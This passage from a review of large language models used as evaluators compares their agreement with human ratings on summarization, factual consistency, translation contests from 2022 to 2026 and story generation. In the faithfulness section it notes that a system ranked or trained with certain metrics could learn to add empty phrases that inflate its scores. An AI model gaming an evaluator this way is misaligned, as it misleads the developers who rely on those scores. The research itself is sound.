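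Averaging Gao, Ruan and colleagues' results in the same way gives almost identical figures, 0.502 for ChatGPT and 0.650 for BARTScore, so the gap was not due to one bad prompt. Neither team explains why BARTScore, an older and much smaller model, did better.

The winning version of BARTScore measures how probable the summary is given the article. When Gao, Ruan and colleagues measured how probable the summary is given the human reference instead, the average correlation fell to −0.32, so raters tended to prefer summaries that were less probable given the reference. NewsRoom's raters may have liked summaries that stayed close to the article's own sentences, which also get higher likelihood scores when the article is the input. With only seven summaries per article, one or two systems that copy heavily could produce much of this effect.

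### RealSumm and the role of the reference

ChatGPT did worst on RealSumm. One of Wang and colleagues' prompts had a sample-level Spearman correlation of 0.195, compared with 0.498 for ROUGE-1. In the pooled results, all four prompts scored between 0.17 and 0.28, while the nine older metrics scored between 0.43 and 0.53.

Wang and colleagues suspected that RealSumm's reference-based human scores favored ROUGE over an evaluator that judges a summary on its merits.

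*QAPyramid* (2024) explains that direct ratings are subjective and hard to reproduce because raters disagree about which content matters. A reference determines in advance which content matters, and splitting it into small facts makes each decision simpler.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) built RealSumm from 100 articles and the output of 25 systems, as described in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*. They split each article's single reference summary into short factual statements, called content units, with an average of 10.5 per article. Four crowd workers then marked which units they could infer from each system's summary. The researchers dropped the worker who disagreed most often with the majority and decided each unit by a majority vote of the other three. A summary's human score is the share of units judged present.

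One reference, about Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto, yields 13 units. The workers found seven of them in a summary by the BART system, for a score of 7/13, or 0.54. The summary lost credit for leaving out the manager, Pep Guardiola, and the megaphone that Thomas Müller used to lead the celebrations. It got no credit for naming the stadium, because the reference does not mention it. A rater who had only the article might well have thought the stadium was more important to include than the megaphone.

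Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) provide the best test of Wang and colleagues' suspicion in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They had one pool of crowd workers rate the same summaries in several ways. The summaries came from 12 systems and covered 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The workers judged how well a summary captured the article's key points in one task, and how similar its content was to the reference in another.

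The two sets of ratings did not agree, as they should have if both tasks measured the choice of content. Their Pearson correlation was −0.25 between systems and 0.07 among summaries of the same article, so no evaluator can closely match both. ROUGE-1 had a system-level Kendall's tau of 0.84 with the reference-based ratings and −0.21 with the article-based ones. So Wang and colleagues were right that the choice of annotation method can decide which metric looks good.

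But if that were the whole explanation, an LLM evaluator should catch up once it sees the reference and knows what to look for. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues tried this too, on a larger benchmark called RoSE, whose human scores also come from content units. They adapted G-Eval to show the model the reference and the summary, and asked how far it agreed that the summary contained all the information in the reference. These are the average Kendall correlations among summaries of the same document:

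| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SamSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.468 | 0.293 | 0.439 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.274 | 0.185 | 0.405 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.164 | 0.136 | 0.248 |

(XSum consists of news articles with very short, freely worded summaries, and SamSum of chat conversations.)

GPT-4 still trailed word overlap on all three datasets, though only slightly on SamSum. When comparing whole systems on CNN/DailyMail, it nearly matched ROUGE-1, at 0.779 against 0.788. The five-point scale may have limited it, since a single whole-number answer cannot distinguish a summary that contains six of the units from one that contains seven. But averaging five sampled answers hardly helped GPT-3.5, which rose from 0.164 to 0.171 on CNN/DailyMail.

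ChatGPT had trouble even with the separate units. Gao, Ruan and colleagues gave it RealSumm's lists and asked the same yes/no questions crowd workers had answered about whether each short fact appeared in a summary. Its answers matched theirs 64.4% of the time. Some of the mismatches must come from the workers, who did not always agree with one another, but this should be one of the easier jobs for an evaluator.

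Likelihood scoring did much better on RealSumm. In Fu and colleagues' sample, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters reached 0.451 with an instruction, close to ROUGE-1's 0.464. The average over all 19 models was 0.398, about twice that of the ChatGPT prompt. Likelihood scoring seems to suit RealSumm because it scores the words themselves, and summaries in that dataset score higher when they are closer to a particular text.

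Reference-based annotation therefore explains why ROUGE does so well on RealSumm, but only partly explains why ChatGPT does so badly. Ratings made without a reference are not necessarily the better standard, either. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also asked workers to rate summaries without seeing the article. Across systems, the ratings of workers who had the article correlated at 0.93 with the ratings of those who didn't, and at 0.88 with summary length. The workers seem to have been rewarding long, pleasant summaries whatever the article contained. They also agreed poorly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22, compared with 0.76 for content units.

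An evaluator with the same preferences would get a high correlation without checking the content. This is probably less of a problem on SummEval, where the raters were experts and agreed with each other much more, but Liu, Fabbri and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with experts.

### Close contests and better summaries

In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could pick the better of two systems, using the 12 SummEval systems that write summaries in their own words. Their main prompt asked ChatGPT for a one-sentence reason and then a score from 1 to 5. For each pair of systems, they compared the scores article by article, giving one point to the system with the higher-scoring summary or half a point to each for a tie. They then checked whether people also preferred the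 system with more points.

ChatGPT agreed with people on 88.6% of the 66 pairs, averaged over the four dimensions, compared with 80.7% for the best version of BARTScore and 67.8% for ROUGE-1. On the 11 pairs with the closest human scores, ChatGPT's agreement fell to 63.6%, the same as a tuned BARTScore. GPT-4 did slightly worse than ChatGPT on both sets, at 84.8% and 61.4%. Shen and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to compare the two summaries directly, but only on the close pairs, where it agreed with people 59.1% of the time.

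This is a serious limitation because developers testing a small improvement need to compare close pairs. It is partly due to the human scores, which can't establish which system is better in some of the 11 pairs. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues estimated that a human study with 100 articles, as in SummEval, has about a 20% chance of detecting a real difference between two systems that are one or two ROUGE-1 points apart. With 500 articles, the chance is about 50%.

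Shen and colleagues also warn that the evaluators' scores tended to follow human scores less closely for better systems. For each of 12 systems, they correlated ChatGPT's scores with the human scores over the system's 100 summaries, and found that the results differed by as much as 0.5 between systems. They then correlated those 12 results with the systems' average human ratings. Kendall's tau was negative on every dimension, from −0.12 to −0.64 for ChatGPT and from −0.24 to −0.85 for GPT-4, although not every figure was statistically significant.

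Shen and colleagues suspect biases in neural models, because ROUGE's correlation did not decline significantly. A simpler explanation may be that when people give nearly all of a system's summaries top marks, little variation is left to predict, so any evaluator's correlation drops. ROUGE's correlation may have held steady only because it was already so low. Under either explanation, a correlation measured on the systems of 2020 is likely to overstate how well the same evaluator can rank the summaries of a much better system.

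As a stopgap, Shen and colleagues suggest prompting the model in two ways and having people rate a system's summaries if the two sets of scores disagree. The alternative prompt is a multiple-choice question with a fixed description for each score. This check worked on some dimensions but not on relevance, and the researchers could not say how much disagreement is too much.

The method's low cost makes it appealing. Gao, Ruan and colleagues spent about $3.20 on rating all of SummEval with ChatGPT and estimated that one human rater would cost $60, assuming five hours of work at $12 an hour. That allows an unrealistic 11 seconds to read and rate each summary. Shen and colleagues estimated that a person needs 10 hours per 100 summaries. At that pace and the same wage, rating the full dataset would take 160 hours and cost $1,920, about 600 times the cost of using ChatGPT.

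### Factual consistency

A summary that reads well but misstates its source can do harm, and several teams studied factual consistency on its own. In three separate tasks, Luo and colleagues asked ChatGPT to say whether a summary was consistent with its article, choose the faithful one of two sentences, and rate consistency from 1 to 10.

The yes/no task used six datasets, in some of which almost all the summaries are consistent. In the SummEval part the share is 90.6%, so a program that always answers "consistent" would be right 90.6% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of summary:

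$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{consistent summaries recognized}}{\text{all consistent summaries}} + \frac{\text{inconsistent summaries recognized}}{\text{all inconsistent summaries}}\right)$$

The program that always answers "consistent" gets 50%. ChatGPT's results, in percent, were as follows:

| Dataset | Share consistent | Best earlier method | ChatGPT, yes or no | ChatGPT, asked to reason first |
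|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 49.8 | 70.4 | 63.3 | 74.3 |
| XSumFaith | 10.2 | 66.4 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| Polytope | 6.6 | 70.3 | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| FactCC | 85.0 | 89.5 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| SummEval | 90.6 | 81.7 | 76.5 | 83.3 |
| FRANK | 33.2 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 82.6 |

With the better prompt, ChatGPT scored higher than the best other method on three datasets and lower on three. It trailed by 9 points on Polytope and 10 on FactCC, and none of its leads was that large. On FRANK it led by only 0.5 points. (Luo and colleagues give 1.0, but that is the lead over a method called SummaC, and the question-answering metric QuestEval had done better than SummaC.) Averaged over the six datasets, ChatGPT roughly matched the best version of SummaC, with 74.0% against 74.4%, even though SummaC, unlike ChatGPT, used a model trained to recognize whether one sentence supports another and a decision threshold tuned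 for each dataset.

On every dataset except XSumFaith, ChatGPT recognized more than 95% of the consistent summaries but missed many of the inconsistent ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, so its score of 61.4% on Polytope means that it caught fewer than 28% of the inconsistent summaries there. On SummEval, its best dataset, it caught fewer than 72%. An evaluator like this is of little use for filtering out errors, since most of the summaries it accepts on a dataset such as Polytope are inconsistent.

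Luo and colleagues think ChatGPT relied too much on similar wording. One article reports that people on welfare accounted for half of the income of the company Radio Rentals. The summary dropped "half of", which changes the meaning, but ChatGPT still judged it consistent. Reliance on wording would also explain the exception, XSumFaith, where ChatGPT more often answered "inconsistent". Systems trained on XSum write more freely, so their summaries share fewer words with the article.

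Given the faulty Radio Rentals sentence and a correct one, ChatGPT chose the correct one and pointed out the missing proportion in the other. It picked the faithful sentence in 85.2% of 373 such pairs, compared with 83.6% for the best earlier metric and 83.9% for human judges. The differences are only five or six pairs, too few to show that ChatGPT was better than people. It is also unclear whether the faithful sentence came first as often as it came second. It comes first in the published template but second in the worked example.

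The ratings from 1 to 10 produced the most impressive result, a Spearman correlation of 0.69 on the 2,250 summaries of FRANK. The best older metric there, FactCC, had 0.30. But FRANK mixes summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and within those two groups ChatGPT's correlation was only 0.46 and 0.27. Pooling probably raised the figure, because an evaluator can achieve a higher correlation by giving one group lower scores overall, even if it is poor at finding the errors within that group. On the XSum group and on SummEval, ChatGPT's correlation was about the same as that of the best older metric.

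Luo and colleagues describe two more failures. In one, ChatGPT disregarded its instructions. A one-sentence summary said that the pundit Paul Merson was unhappy about a player's call-up to the England squad. All three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. ChatGPT gave it 1 out of 10 because the summary left out other details, although ChatGPT had been instructed to judge only whether the article supported the summary's claims.

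The other is false reasoning, for which Luo and colleagues give a less convincing example. ChatGPT accepted a summary saying that Italy's prime minister, Matteo Renzi, had won the latest stage of a parliamentary vote. Luo and colleagues object that both houses had to approve the bill. But the passage they quote says that the lower house gave the bill final approval, and it mentions delays between the houses only as a general problem, so ChatGPT's answer looks defensible. The reply does have a different weakness, which is that ChatGPT gave its verdict before its reasons, so the reasoning it had been told to do could not affect the answer.

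G-Eval judged the consistency of summaries better with a stronger model. Liu and colleagues tested it on QAGS, a dataset of consistency judgements on summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The average Spearman correlation with those judgements over the two halves was 0.611 for G-Eval with GPT-4, 0.575 for the trained evaluator UniEval and 0.461 for G-Eval with GPT-3.5. As on SummEval, the zero-shot method beat the trained evaluator only with GPT-4.

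The two halves of QAGS also show that shared wording can be misleading. On the CNN/DailyMail half, where summaries stay close to the article, BARTScore reached 0.680 and GPT-4 0.685. On the XSum half, BARTScore fell to 0.159 and GPT-4 only to 0.537. Gao, Ruan and colleagues found a similar split when they asked ChatGPT whether the article supported single sentences from QAGS. ChatGPT was correct 84.9% of the time on CNN/DailyMail, about the same as an older metric called DAE, and 75.7% of the time on XSum, where DAE was correct 63.6% of the time. They did not test UniEval.

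### Later evaluators of faithfulness

As newer trained evaluators and LLMs appeared, researchers studied more than agreement with human labels. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether these metrics detect errors or respond to surface features that correlate with them. They compared five older or trained metrics with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which they prompted for a score using Wang and colleagues' template. Most of the summaries came from LLMs, whose mistakes tend to be subtler than those of the systems in SummEval.

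They first trained a simple classifier to predict the human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier got it right with confidence, and as hard if the classifier got it wrong, unless it was very unsure. Every metric did worse on the hard summaries, though GPT-4o-mini was among those that held up best. The dependence on wording that Luo and colleagues had noticed in ChatGPT had weakened by then but not disappeared.

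Another test paired each summary containing a known error with a version that a person had corrected. A good metric should score the corrected version higher, and its score should barely change after a harmless paraphrase. GPT-4o-mini was the only metric that consistently did both. Some trained evaluators' scores changed more when a summary was reworded than when a factual error was corrected.

The scores of most trained evaluators were also easy to inflate. AlignScore, a trained evaluator, gave a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date a score of 0.33. When Ramprasad and Wallace added a sentence asserting that the summary followed from the document, the score rose to 0.76. Across the data, adding such empty phrases raised the scores of several trained metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, as much as correcting a real error did. The phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores. If the trained metrics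 are used to rank or train systems, a system could learn to add these phrases.

GPT-4o-mini sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used Wikipedia articles with a fact replaced by a false claim. A summary that repeats the false claim is faithful to such an article, and one that gives the true fact is not. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with normal articles and 3.1% with altered ones.

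That is still a low error rate, but the errors are concentrated where a source contradicts what the model learned in training, as fiction, corrected records and recent news all can. A faithful summary of such a source may contradict that knowledge too. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable, so its results on hard summaries probably understate what a current evaluator can do. It is harder to extrapolate from the altered-article test, because the more a model knows, the more a source can contradict.

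## How well did they judge translations, and does the result hold across languages?

Translation researchers were better prepared than most to test LLM evaluators, because they already ran an annual contest for metrics. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects output from many translation systems, has professionals annotate it, and invites research groups to submit metrics that try to predict the professionals' judgments. Kocmi and Federmann tested GEMBA, their direct rating method, on the 2022 contest data. With GPT-4, it ranked whole systems better than any metric entered that year. On single segments, it matched the best of the trained metrics or fell slightly behind them.

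### The WMT22 test

The data cover English to German, English to Russian, and Chinese to English. Each language pair has about 2,000 source sentences from news, social media, conversations and e-commerce. The 54 sets of translations, most by machines and a few by people, contain about 106,000 segments in all. OpenAI said it trained its models on data up to September 2021. The test sets came out in 2022, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers.

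The human standard is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators highlight each error in the translation and give it a category, such as mistranslation or punctuation, and a severity. Fixed weights then turn the errors into penalty points. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) list WMT's weights in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled for anyone to separate its errors gets 25. A segment's score is the sum of its penalties, and a system's score is the average over its segments, so lower is better. In the 2024 contest, GPT-4's translations from English to German averaged 1.58, equivalent to about one major error in every three segments.

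GEMBA had the model score each segment separately from 0 to 100, then averaged the scores for each system. With a human reference in the prompt, GPT-4 put 89.8% of system pairs in the same order as the MQM scores did. The figure was 85.0% for the best earlier metric, a trained evaluator from Google called MetricX XXL, and 70.8% for BLEU. The 54 sets of translations form only a few hundred pairs, so GPT-4 matched the MQM order on perhaps one or two dozen more pairs than MetricX XXL did.

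Without a reference translation, GPT-4's accuracy fell only to 87.6%, still above every other metric that used one. The best earlier reference-free metric, COMETKiwi, reached 78.8%. This setting is more useful because people with new text to translate rarely have a human translation of it.

The method worked only with the stronger models. These are the accuracies for the same prompt with different GPT models, in percent:

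| | Babbage | Curie | Davinci-002 | ChatGPT | Davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a reference | 39.1 | 54.4 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| Without a reference | 55.8 | 51.8 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 87.6 |

The two GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, were near chance. Davinci-002, the first GPT-3.5 model in the test, was about as good as MetricX XXL. OpenAI had published little about how these models differed, so the test cannot separate the effects of size and training. Later models did not improve steadily, and ChatGPT did worse than Davinci-002.

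### Why single segments were harder

The ranking of the metrics changes when the question is which of two translations of the same kind of text is better. The last three columns give the segment-level Kendall's tau:

| | System-level accuracy | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with a reference | 89.8% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, without a reference | 87.6% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
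| MetricX XXL | 85.0% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| COMET-22 | 83.9% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| COMETKiwi, without a reference | 78.8% | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| BLEU | 70.8% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Kocmi and Federmann suspect that ties are part of the reason. With a reference, GPT-4 gave 53% of segments a score of 95, and 83% a score of 90, 95 or 100. Without one, it gave 61% a 95. If the scores of two translations were independent draws from these distributions, they would tie about 34% of the time with a reference and 41% without. Kendall's tau-b, the version used here, penalizes many of those ties.

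Ties do less harm to system averages. Suppose one system scores 95 on 70% of its segments and 80 on the rest, while another scores 95 on 60% and 80 on the rest. Their averages are 90.5 and 89.0. Over 2,000 segments, chance would typically move that difference by only about 0.2, so it is unlikely to reverse the ranking, even though the evaluator used just two scores.

But ties cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-4 tied more often without a reference than with one, and still had a higher tau without one in two of the three language pairs. MetricX XXL also shows the reverse pattern, with better agreement on segments and worse on systems. GPT-4's mistakes may have been closer to random, and random mistakes cancel out in an average, whereas a consistent preference for one system's style does not.

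### Error marking

A model can also list and categorize the errors in a translation, as MQM annotators do. Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Errors*, asked Google's PaLM-2 models to do this and called the method AutoMQM. It agreed with people better than scores from the same models did, and the gain was largest for the larger models. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, did the same with GPT-4, without giving it a reference translation.

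Take the German sentence "Der Arzt riet ihr, zwei Wochen lang keinen Sport zu treiben", which means that the doctor advised her to do no sport for two weeks. Suppose that a system translates it as "The doctor adviced her to do no sport for two months". Error marking then has three steps:

1. The prompt shows the model the source and the translation, along with the error categories and definitions of the severities (critical, major and minor).
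2. The model lists the errors. Here it should find "months" (accuracy, mistranslation) and "adviced" (fluency, spelling).
3. A program adds up the penalties. The usual weights are 25 for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. If "months" is major and "adviced" is minor, the total is 6, and the score is −6.

The list shows a developer what went wrong, which a score of 80 does not. However, the result depends heavily on the severity assigned to each error. GEMBA-MQM's prompt defines a major error as one that disrupts the flow of the text, and a minor error as one that neither disrupts the flow nor hinders comprehension. "Two months" reads well, so a model that took the definitions literally would call it minor, for a total penalty of 2, even though the patient would rest for far too long.

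GEMBA-MQM's prompt includes three worked examples, so the method is not zero-shot. The examples are the same for every language pair, so nobody has to annotate new ones for a new language. AutoMQM drew its examples from existing MQM annotations, and Fernandes and colleagues could test it on only two language pairs.

On the WMT22 data, error marking with GPT-4 reached 89.4% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for the plain 0 to 100 prompt without a reference. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, error marking was slightly less accurate than the plain prompt (86.5% against 86.9%), which fits the finding that larger models benefit more. GPT-4's gain is not decisive, because another original GEMBA prompt, which asks for one of five quality labels, had already reached 91.2% without a reference.

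The 2023 contest was a stricter test because its data were new to everyone. GEMBA-MQM had the highest system-level accuracy, at 96.5%, but was in the same statistical group as XCOMET, a trained evaluator that scored 95.2%. GEMBA-MQM was in the third group on the contest's combined measure, half of which came from single segments.

Kocmi and Federmann also ran the method on internal Microsoft data for 15 languages paired with English. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo because they had no access to GPT-4 for this test. The method agreed with people on 78.4% of the 4,468 system pairs, compared with 79.9% for COMETKiwi and 66.8% for BLEU.

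That test also showed that an evaluator's detailed list of errors can be wrong. An earlier version of the prompt included a category for local conventions, such as date and currency formats, and the model put 32% of all the errors it marked in that category. It marked the word "Euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about a ticket price, possibly because the Czech Republic does not use the euro. When the researchers removed the category, about half of these supposed errors disappeared and the model moved the other half to other categories.

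### The contests of 2024 to 2026

Later contests changed how they measure agreement. For whole systems, they use soft pairwise accuracy, which takes account of how certain each ranking is:

$$\text{soft pairwise accuracy} = \text{average over system pairs of } \big(1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{evaluator}}|\big)$$

Here p is the p-value from a test of whether the first system is better. If people rate two systems as equal (p = 0.5) and the evaluator's scores strongly favor the first (p = 0.01), the pair counts as 0.51. Ordinary accuracy would count it as 0 or 1, largely by chance. For segments, the contests use the measure that Deutsch and colleagues proposed, which is the share of pairs that a metric orders or ties correctly. The organizers choose, for each metric, how small a difference in scores counts as a tie.

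In 2024, Freitag and colleagues ranked 26 metrics on three language pairs. GEMBA-ESA, a version of GEMBA that marks errors before giving a score, averaged 0.711 over both levels. It placed in the second statistical group, just behind three metrics trained on human ratings: MetaMetrics-MT (0.725), MetricX-24 (0.721) and XCOMET (0.719). BLEU averaged 0.589.

GEMBA-ESA's results varied widely between languages. On whole systems, it had the highest figure for English to Spanish, at 0.838, and was in the top group for Japanese to Chinese. For English to German it had only 0.793, against 0.905 for XCOMET. Freitag and colleagues point out that English–German appears in the contest every year, whereas the other two pairs were new, so the trained metrics had no ratings from those pairs to learn from. This didn't put GEMBA-ESA at a disadvantage, because it prompts a model instead of training one on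 ratings.

The 2025 contest made that situation the rule, with 16 language pairs, many of them new. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, also gave the same prompt to 12 general-purpose LLMs, with no examples, no training and no reference. This is the largest zero-shot test in translation so far. For most languages, human annotators followed a protocol called ESA, in which they mark errors without categories and then set a slider between 0 and 100. These are some of the results for the 14 language pairs that had references:

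| Evaluator | Type | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Zero-shot LLM | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model (OpenAI's o3) | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Zero-shot LLM | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted LLM (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding metric | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap of character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained evaluator | 0.711 | 0.530 |
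| COMET-22 | Trained evaluator | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zero-shot LLM | 0.663 | 0.269 |
| Mistral 7B | Zero-shot LLM | 0.527 | 0.274 |

The 2022 result held for whole systems. A small model was not at the top, but a strong model with a simple prompt was, and its lead over the trained evaluators had grown. Part of that lead is an artifact, because some translation systems had used metrics such as COMET in training and so learned to produce translations that score well on them. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have done this, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and GPT-4.1 fell to 0.840, which halved the difference between them.

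The segment results are much harder to interpret. The simplest metrics came first, and Lavie and colleagues say they do not fully understand why. They mention that the texts were unusually difficult, the segments were as long as paragraphs, and there were fewer of them than in earlier years. As a control, the organizers included a trained evaluator that sees only the translation, so it cannot know whether the translation is accurate. It scored 0.494, slightly more than GPT-4.1, which makes the measure itself look doubtful.

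Coarse scores probably hurt the zero-shot models again. People who use a slider from 0 to 100 seldom give two translations the same score. The organizers' adjustment for ties can merge two scores that are close, but it cannot separate identical ones. This would explain why Claude 4 nearly matched GPT-4.1 on systems but trailed it by so much on segments. It also fits the results of GEMBA-v2, which used a smaller model from the GPT-4.1 family with a different prompt and did better on segments than GPT-4.1.

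Marking errors precisely was still difficult in 2025. A separate task required evaluators to find the exact location and severity of each error, and every team that entered used an LLM. Lavie and colleagues report a significant gap between these systems and people, with large differences between languages. Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) added human annotators to the rankings of several WMT contests and found signs that the best metrics may have caught up with them, though the paper also questions that conclusion.

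In 2026 the contest put error marking first. According to WMT26 (2026), entrants had to mark each error as major or minor, and the organizers could then calculate a score by subtracting from 100 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. The sentence about the doctor would score 87.5. Four of the five planned baselines were general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and the fifth was a trained evaluator.

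Developers of translation models also use this approach. *Hy-MT3* (2026) uses an LLM evaluator with a detailed rubric as its primary measure of translation quality, and checks it against WMT26's human scores. At the segment level, WMT26 replaced the 2025 accuracy measure with a version of Pearson's correlation computed on differences between pairs of translations, so its segment-level figures are not comparable with those above.

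### Languages with less data

GEMBA's original languages, English, German, Russian and Chinese, are among those with the most text for a model to learn from. Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Struggle*, tested eight language pairs with much less. They gave four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters several prompts, GEMBA's among them, and no reference. OpenChat-3.5 was the best model on every pair. The table compares its best zero-shot Spearman correlation with those of two evaluators trained on human ratings for these same pairs:

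| | OpenChat-3.5, zero-shot | TransQuest, trained | CometKiwi, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Gujarati | 0.249 | 0.630 | 0.637 |
| English–Hindi | 0.254 | 0.478 | 0.615 |
| English–Marathi | 0.276 | 0.606 | 0.546 |
| English–Tamil | 0.363 | 0.603 | 0.635 |
| English–Telugu | 0.145 | 0.358 | 0.338 |
| Estonian–English | 0.619 | 0.760 | 0.860 |
| Nepali–English | 0.487 | 0.718 | 0.789 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.441 | 0.579 | 0.703 |

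The zero-shot correlations average 0.35, compared with 0.64 for CometKiwi. The other three models did worse, and Llama-2-7B's correlation with the GEMBA prompt was 0.006 for Gujarati. All the models did better when the translation was into English. Sindhujan and colleagues trace some of the errors to names, to words carried over from another script, and to how the models split these languages into tokens.

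We can conclude little about the leading models from these results, because all four models were small, and in GEMBA's own test the weaker models failed even on German. Telugu was also hard for the trained evaluators, so the human ratings for it may be noisy. The study does show that a trained evaluator is a much better choice than a small open model when ratings for the language exist.

The 2025 contest tested much stronger models on a failure that is common in such languages, which is output in the wrong language, dialect or script. Some systems answered in standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or wrote Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic letters. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each evaluator could pick out the catastrophic translations, those that people had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of bad translations caught with the share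 of alarms that were correct. In percent:

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| Control that sees only the source | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The control has no access to the translations, so its 76% for Arabic is roughly what an evaluator would get by rejecting everything. Claude 4 scored only slightly higher. On Serbian, both models did far better than the control but still fell well short of the human annotator.

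Comparing languages is difficult because the texts and raters usually differ as well. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, avoided this problem by using the same 500 responses to instructions in seven languages. Ten models rated the responses from 1 to 5. Ratings from nine of the models correlated least with human scores in Telugu, and ratings from seven correlated most in English.

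The size of the gap depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average Pearson correlation of 0.76 in English, French and German and 0.73 in Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. For Llama 3.1 70B, the averages were 0.68 and 0.59. Some of the difference may come from the translated texts rather than the models, because each item has the same human score in every language, even if the text lost quality in translation.

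References usually helped in the translation contests, as with GPT-4 in 2022. *Lost in the Source Language* (2024), in Sindhujan and colleagues' summary, found that a reference improved LLMs' judgements of translations but the source text made them worse, perhaps because the models had trouble comparing meaning across two languages. But when Chang and colleagues added a reference answer to their prompts, most of the evaluators got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 0.20 in Telugu and almost nothing in English or German. Their task involves only one language at a time and allows many good answers, so a reference answer may have distracted the evaluators more than it helped them.

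Most researchers who use LLM evaluators in other languages never find out how large these problems are. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers. Of the 650 that mentioned LLM judges, only 33 used one to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting. Of those 33, 26 used GPT models as judges, and ten used only GPT models. None of the 33 covered Indigenous American or Pacific Island languages.

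Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels, but some did so only in the easiest language. One team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but tested it against human ratings only in English. Three papers used a judge on text in low-resource languages without checking the judge at all.

The few direct tests that the review cites are discouraging. Fu and Liu found that judges' verdicts across 25 languages had an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is chance. Larger models and multilingual training did not reliably improve consistency. In another test, which covered nine languages, GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. A developer who relied on these scores could conclude that a system works well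 in the languages where it is weakest.

The review recommends having people rate at least a small sample in every language. Where references exist, it also advises using an old metric such as chrF alongside the LLM evaluator, because counting shared characters is an easy way to detect text in the wrong language or script.

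## Did the result carry over to stories, dialogue and descriptions of data?

Good stories and conversational replies can vary much more than good summaries or translations, which are limited by their source text. This makes a single reference less useful and should favor an evaluator that needs none. Results from 2023 partly support this. ChatGPT beat the older metrics by a large margin on stories. On dialogue, zero-shot evaluators roughly matched the best trained one, and on descriptions of data they had no clear advantage.

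### Short stories

Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on OpenMEVA-ROC, a dataset in which five models continue the same story openings and people rate the overall quality of each result. These are the Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

| Evaluator | Sample level | Dataset level |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 0.507 | 0.471 |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100, with a reference | 0.411 | 0.363 |
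| ChatGPT, stars | 0.472 | 0.415 |
| ChatGPT, stars, with a reference | 0.478 | 0.346 |
| Perplexity | 0.324 | 0.306 |
| BERTScore | 0.140 | 0.081 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.014 | −0.023 |
| BARTScore | −0.065 | −0.065 |

Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(h_t \mid h_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity is a likelihood score averaged over the tokens, computed without any instruction and expressed on a different scale. The three-token text from the earlier example, with a mean log-probability of −1.07, has a perplexity of about 2.9. Lower values mean more predictable text.

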